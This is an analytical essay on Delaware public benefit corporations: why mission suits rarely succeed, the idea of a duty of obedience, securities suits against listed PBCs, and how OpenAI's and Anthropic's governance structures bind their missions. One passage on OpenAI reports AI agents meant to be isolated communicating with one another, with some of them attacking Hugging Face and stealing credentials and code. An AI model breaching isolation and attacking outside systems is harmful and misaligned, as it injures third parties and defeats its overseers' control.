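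If the minutes instead mention only money, she has about as good a case as she could hope for. She still has to show that the directors were uninformed, because they are disinterested despite their shares and a move that saves $4 million a year is not waste. The wording of *Drakes Landing* could make that harder. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must plead facts suggesting that the directors did not reasonably inform themselves "as to the three interests". Sidley takes this to mean that the directors must have been uninformed about all three. On that reading, the board could keep the safe harbor by pointing to its careful study of the savings, even if it ignored the workers and patients.

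That can hardly be right, since directors who know about only one interest have nothing to balance it against. Cook was dealing with plaintiffs who raised only the financial interest, and had no reason to consider the opposite complaint. A later court could hold that being uninformed about any one of the three interests is enough, but the present wording still gives the hearing-aid directors a respectable argument for dismissal.

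If the shareholder wins, damages are unlikely, because in a derivative suit they would go to the company, which has saved money. The court could block the move until the board considers the workers and the named benefit, but the statute gives it no basis for telling the board how much weight each deserves. The directors could then hold a proper meeting and approve the same move again. The order would achieve little if the plant had already closed. The most she can realistically expect is a delay, which might give the workers time to bargain or embarrass the company into reversing its decision.

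### Would a duty of obedience help?

Before Delaware had a PBC statute, Lacovara argued that directors of benefit corporations owe a duty of obedience to their company's stated benefit purposes, in addition to the duties of care and loyalty. Directors of nonprofits owe a similar duty. He cites a British case in which the court accepted that an animal-welfare charity could exclude from membership supporters of fox hunting who wanted to change its policy.

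Lacovara found support for the duty in the early statutes, which made public benefit a corporate purpose and, in several states, allowed lawsuits for failing to pursue it. Under some of those statutes, directors owed no duty to a mission's beneficiaries, but he argued that directors can owe a duty to a purpose without owing one to any particular person.

Lacovara's proposed standard of review is milder than its name suggests. It would keep the business judgment rule but require directors to have given "informed consideration" to the benefit purposes. This would help the hearing-aid shareholder, because a board that ignored the mission would lose the court's deference however well it had studied the savings. But a board that discussed the mission for twenty minutes and then moved the plant would probably keep that deference. Lacovara also suggested requiring plaintiffs to prove a breach by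 clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, which could cancel out much of what they gained from the new requirement.

The comparison with nonprofits is also imperfect, because a PBC's directors can usually explain neglecting one interest as serving another, while a charity that exists to protect animals can't easily defend promoting hunting. A duty of obedience would constrain directors more if the charter contained a specific promise, such as selling a fixed share of devices at cost to low-income patients. Lacovara himself thought a written statement of purposes would help courts identify and dismiss frivolous suits.

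Delaware's courts probably could not adopt his proposal by themselves, since section 365(b) already specifies when directors have satisfied their duties to the company. Dorff thinks it is too soon for legislators to strengthen enforcement. He worries that companies would have to spend time fighting meritless suits and that founders would avoid the form. That objection is serious against letting anyone sue over any decision, but much weaker against a rule that directors must at least consider the mission, which the statute already requires.

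### Where investors do sue

Lawyers who bring shareholder suits usually get paid out of what they recover, and a mission claim offers little to recover. Also, few PBCs have many outside investors. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to soon.

Some listed public benefit corporations (PBCs) have been sued under federal securities law, which lets investors recover losses caused by a company's misleading statements. Plaintiffs in these suits need not own 2% of the company or show that directors failed to balance competing interests. Park (2025), in *Will Public Benefit Companies Commit Securities Fraud?*, found that three of the 14 listed PBCs named in a book by Dorff had been sued in federal class actions.

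Zymergen, a biotechnology company, went public in April 2021 at a valuation of $5.2 billion. Less than four months later it admitted that the market for its main product, a film for touchscreens, was much smaller than it had said. A court let the investors' suit proceed, and Zymergen separately paid $30 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In May 2021 the president of AppHarvest, which grew tomatoes in a Kentucky greenhouse, said the company had not had trouble with recruiting or staffing. Investors alleged that it was struggling to keep and train workers, and the court found enough evidence of knowing deception for their suit to continue. Zymergen and AppHarvest both later went bankrupt. The third defendant, the shoe company Allbirds, won dismissal of the first complaint, but the plaintiffs' amended complaint was pending when Park wrote.

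Park suggests that companies with a public mission may be more exposed to investor suits because they make more promises. He points to the Honest Company, which is not a PBC but advertises safer and greener baby products. A court let investors sue over its statements about diapers that had drawn customer complaints. Park's earlier article, *ESG Securities Fraud* (2023), noted that courts have been skeptical of securities claims about environmental and social risks, partly because such claims could make liability too broad.

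These suits can punish a PBC for misleading investors about its workers or products, as the AppHarvest case shows, but only if the investors lost money. If the hearing-aid company were listed, promised to keep its plant and then closed it, its shares might well rise on the news, and shareholders who kept their shares would have no loss to sue over.

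## The form as a signal and a commitment

Dorff agrees that mission suits will usually fail, but still recommends the form. He calls the statutes "imperfect enforcement tools" but "excellent reinforcement tools" for companies that sincerely want to pursue a mission.

### Reinforcing a mission that founders already hold

Dorff expects reinforcement to work partly inside the company. A board that takes its balancing duty seriously will ask how each decision might harm society, and writing a benefit report gives it a reason to look back over the year. Prospective employees, customers and investors can also tell from the form what sort of company they are dealing with. People who joined because of the mission may then object or leave if the company drops it. At the hearing-aid company, an engineer who took a pay cut to work on cheaper devices might quit over the plant closure, which would hurt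 the company even without a court ruling.

The evidence for this is thin. Dorff cites Patrick Corrigan's finding that listed PBCs disclosed more than comparable ordinary companies about some workforce matters, such as employee engagement and the board's oversight. But companies that care about their workers may be more likely both to choose the form and to disclose more. Dorff also writes that most companies do not comply with the reporting requirement, so many boards must be missing the yearly review he counts among the form's advantages.

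Dorff's other evidence is *The Future or Fancy?*, a 2021 study of venture capital that he wrote with James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon. According to McDonnell's *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, the study found that benefit corporations had been relatively successful in attracting money from ordinary venture capital funds. This counters the worry that nobody would finance a company whose directors may sacrifice profit, but it does not show that the funds cared about the missions or that the companies kept to them. A fund might accept a mission duty because it expects nobody to enforce it. To show that the form helped companies raise money, a study would also have to estimate what they could have raised as ordinary corporations.

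### When imitation pays

McDonnell, who helped create the benefit corporation statutes, draws a less optimistic conclusion from the same finding. He uses Dorff's distinction between "profit-plus" investors, who will accept a lower return in exchange for real social good, and "purpose-for-profit" investors, who back a mission because they expect it to make money and want managers to be free to drop it when it doesn't. McDonnell thinks ordinary companies already serve purpose-for-profit investors well enough, and that the benefit corporation form should help founders who would give up some profit find profit-plus investors.

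Those investors need a reason to believe the founder. McDonnell imagines one who wants to tell them they can sue if she is lying about the mission. Her offer means little if the suit is bound to fail, so he calls adopting the form "cheap talk". He fears that founders who care only about profit will copy the sincere ones, let down their customers and staff, and ruin the form's reputation.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the PBC label is worth 10 to a company, through extra sales and easier hiring, and costs 2 in paperwork and legal advice. An insincere founder who adopts it gains 8. If a successful suit would cost that founder 50 and the chance of one is *p*, imitation is profitable only while 10 − 2 − 50*p* is above zero, or *p* is below 16%. Given how rarely courts could award damages, 50 is a high estimate. If the worst a court would do is delay a plan, at a cost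 of 10, the chance of a successful suit would have to exceed 80% to make imitation unprofitable.

Imitators also make the label less valuable to everyone else. Suppose customers know what share of PBCs are sincere but can't tell which ones, and the label's value is proportional to that share. If nobody sues, insincere founders will keep adopting the form until only one PBC in five is sincere. The label is then worth 2, which just covers its cost, so sincere founders gain nothing from it. With a 4% chance of a successful suit, imitation stops when two in five are sincere. The label is then worth 4, and a sincere founder gains 2. On these assumptions, even fairly weak enforcement helps sincere founders.

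That result holds only if courts can tell the two kinds of founder apart. If sincere founders are just as likely to lose a suit, the threat deters them too, which is part of Dorff's worry about litigation. Customers and employees can also impose the penalty. If a company loses 50 because they abandon it for neglecting its mission, the 16% threshold applies to the chance of being found out. Dorff's defense relies on this kind of pressure, but customers and employees have difficulty applying it in Delaware, where a company is allowed to show its benefit report only to shareholders.

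### Firmer rules or more companies

Brakman Reiser wants a form that the public has better reason to trust. In her response to Dorff's 2024 book on PBCs, she pointed to the British community interest company, whose dividends to investors are capped, and to Romanian social enterprises, which must devote a fixed percentage of profits to their social purposes. A dividend cap can deter imitators without a lawsuit because the founders and investors who most want profit would lose the most from it. A breach of the cap would also be much easier to prove than a failure to balance. However, a cap would not stop the hearing-aid company from closing its plant. Brakman Reiser acknowledges that such rules may prevent companies from raising enough capital to grow.

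Dorff would let each company design its own tests. A board might set minimum levels for both earnings and employee welfare, or a developer might set the percentage of low-income housing in a building. McDonnell thinks such measures could help, but he worries that managers will concentrate on whatever the company measures and neglect the rest.

McDonnell would rather change who makes the decisions. Employees, customers and local communities could elect directors, sit on councils that set policy on matters such as workplace safety, or gain the right to sue. They would negotiate the trade-offs among themselves. At the hearing-aid company, directors elected by the workers could have argued against the move before the board voted. McDonnell accepts that decisions would be slower and that the groups would often disagree. His proposal works best when the people affected are easy to identify, and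 an AI company could not hold an election among everyone its mission is supposed to benefit.

Dorff replies that if the law is too strict now, too few companies will adopt the form to meaningfully affect the economy. He sees the current statutes as an experiment in which companies can try stronger commitments through their charters and shareholder agreements. According to McDonnell, Dorff accepts that the statutes will eventually need better enforcement. McDonnell wants better enforcement now because he thinks tougher rules would deter only founders who should not be using the form.

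Dorff's reply does not address one problem with waiting. Once thousands of companies have adopted a lenient form, they will have a reason to oppose a stricter one, and in Delaware most could leave it by majority vote. But the sincere founders McDonnell describes can already bind themselves more tightly than the statute requires. OpenAI and Anthropic have both added such controls, though OpenAI did so under pressure from two states.

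### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit controlled a business that capped its investors' profits. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn that business into a PBC in which the nonprofit would be a minority shareholder without control. The plan needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, and OpenAI dropped it after talks with them.

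They accepted a different arrangement in October 2025, which Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The new arrangement removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the PBC and appoints all its directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other voting shares can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the Foundation can replace those directors immediately.

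The PBC's charter says that on safety and security issues the board "must solely consider the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This is much stricter than the balancing requirement, because directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. For example, they can't justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to the revenue it would bring in. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board.

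Enforcement depends mainly on the attorneys general. They made these terms a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, and can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who disregard the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the resolve, means or political clout to do so effectively. A PBC shareholder might argue that a suit over the safety clause is not about balancing, so neither the ownership threshold nor the section 365(b) safe harbor applies. That argument is untested, and the charter's exculpation clause would still limit damages.

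The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), which considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", calls the safety clause the most important of 20 concessions the attorneys general secured. In September 2026 it criticized how the arrangement was working, largely because of an incident OpenAI disclosed in July. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and stole internal credentials and code.

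OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. When agents brought down one of its servers on July 4, OpenAI fixed the problem and was running cybersecurity tests again three days later. It realized that its own models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face reported it publicly.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee's members are all part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. OpenAI had also not yet named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which it had to do within a year of the restructuring. The committee has used its powers, though. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and that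 the company had not pushed back.

The safety clause limits what directors may consider, but employees decided to let the test continue and later to resume testing. The clause does little when a decision never reaches the board. Goldblatt similarly argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's controls respond to the wrong triggers. Steady commercial pressure may never produce a formal decision for anyone to veto.

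His main argument is that OpenAI reversed the PBC's intended use. Delaware designed the form for ordinary businesses that add a mission, and the statute protects directors who give up profit to pursue it. OpenAI already had a mission and adopted the form to legitimize profit, so the same protections now cover directors who give up some of the mission for profit, and exculpation shields them from damages. Not For Private Gain had made a related objection in a 2025 letter, warning that PBC directors would have no primary duty to advance the charitable mission.

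The safety clause largely answers both objections, but only for safety and security decisions, and OpenAI has not said publicly how broadly it interprets those words. When its directors decide what to charge or which countries to serve, they may need only to balance the mission against profit and other interests. The Foundation could replace directors who balanced these badly. But as of September, all the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so they would mostly be reviewing their own decisions.

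### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, but it says the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Anthropic's board may weigh shareholders' returns in safety decisions, which OpenAI's board may not, and the trust's own purposes include those returns.

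A supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch", since it would presumably let shareholders dismiss the trustees and the directors they chose. Anthropic has not disclosed how large the supermajority must be, though its advisers say the requirement grows over time. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how difficult the trust would be to end, which weakens it as a commitment device.

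Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, 2026. When it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the structure had changed. A company organized by the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Employees other than the founders will get a separate class of stock that votes only on certain matters. The trust will still elect most of the board.

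Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Fried and Reiter, writing in May, had expected the founders' ability to block the kill switch to shrink as the company issued more shares. The new arrangement seems to give insiders much more say over the trust's future than Fried and Reiter expected. That could protect the mission from outside investors, but it also makes the mission depend more on the founders. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). If they keep that promise, they have less to gain personally from abandoning the mission.

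The listing, which Anthropic planned for November, would also lower the ownership threshold for mission suits to $2 million. While the company was private, a suit required a 2% stake, worth $7.6 billion at February's valuation of $380 billion. Each founder reportedly held less than that, about $7 billion.

### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people like OpenAI's Foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees, who can override investors for the sake of a mission and answer only to themselves. Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because founders, investors and employees paid in stock all press for growth. Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

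Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and protect the social mission. In July 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently.

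The second example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and the board gave in. Most of the directors left, and some of the researchers best known for caring about safety later founded competing companies.

These cases are a warning to investors, but they do not clearly show that the guardians had too much power. Both boards could make a dramatic decision but not carry it out, because Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and OpenAI's employees could leave. With more power, or better judgment about how much they had, the guardians might have achieved what they wanted. Fried and Reiter also concede that the OpenAI directors may have had other reasons for firing Altman. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration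 related to one of the disputes they discuss.

They think Anthropic's kill switch makes a similar crisis less likely there but weakens protection for the mission. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do the public much good, since competitors would take any profitable work those companies refused.

Goldblatt places more importance on the people in charge. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the Department of Defense at serious commercial risk. OpenAI, which had more elaborate controls, did not visibly resist. He attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader rather than to corporate form. A single episode involving two companies can't separate the two causes, but it fits Dorff's view that the form is most useful to people who already believe in the mission. Leaders' conviction does not solve McDonnell's problem, because investors and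 employees have to decide whether to trust a company before they know how its leaders will act when the mission costs the company money.
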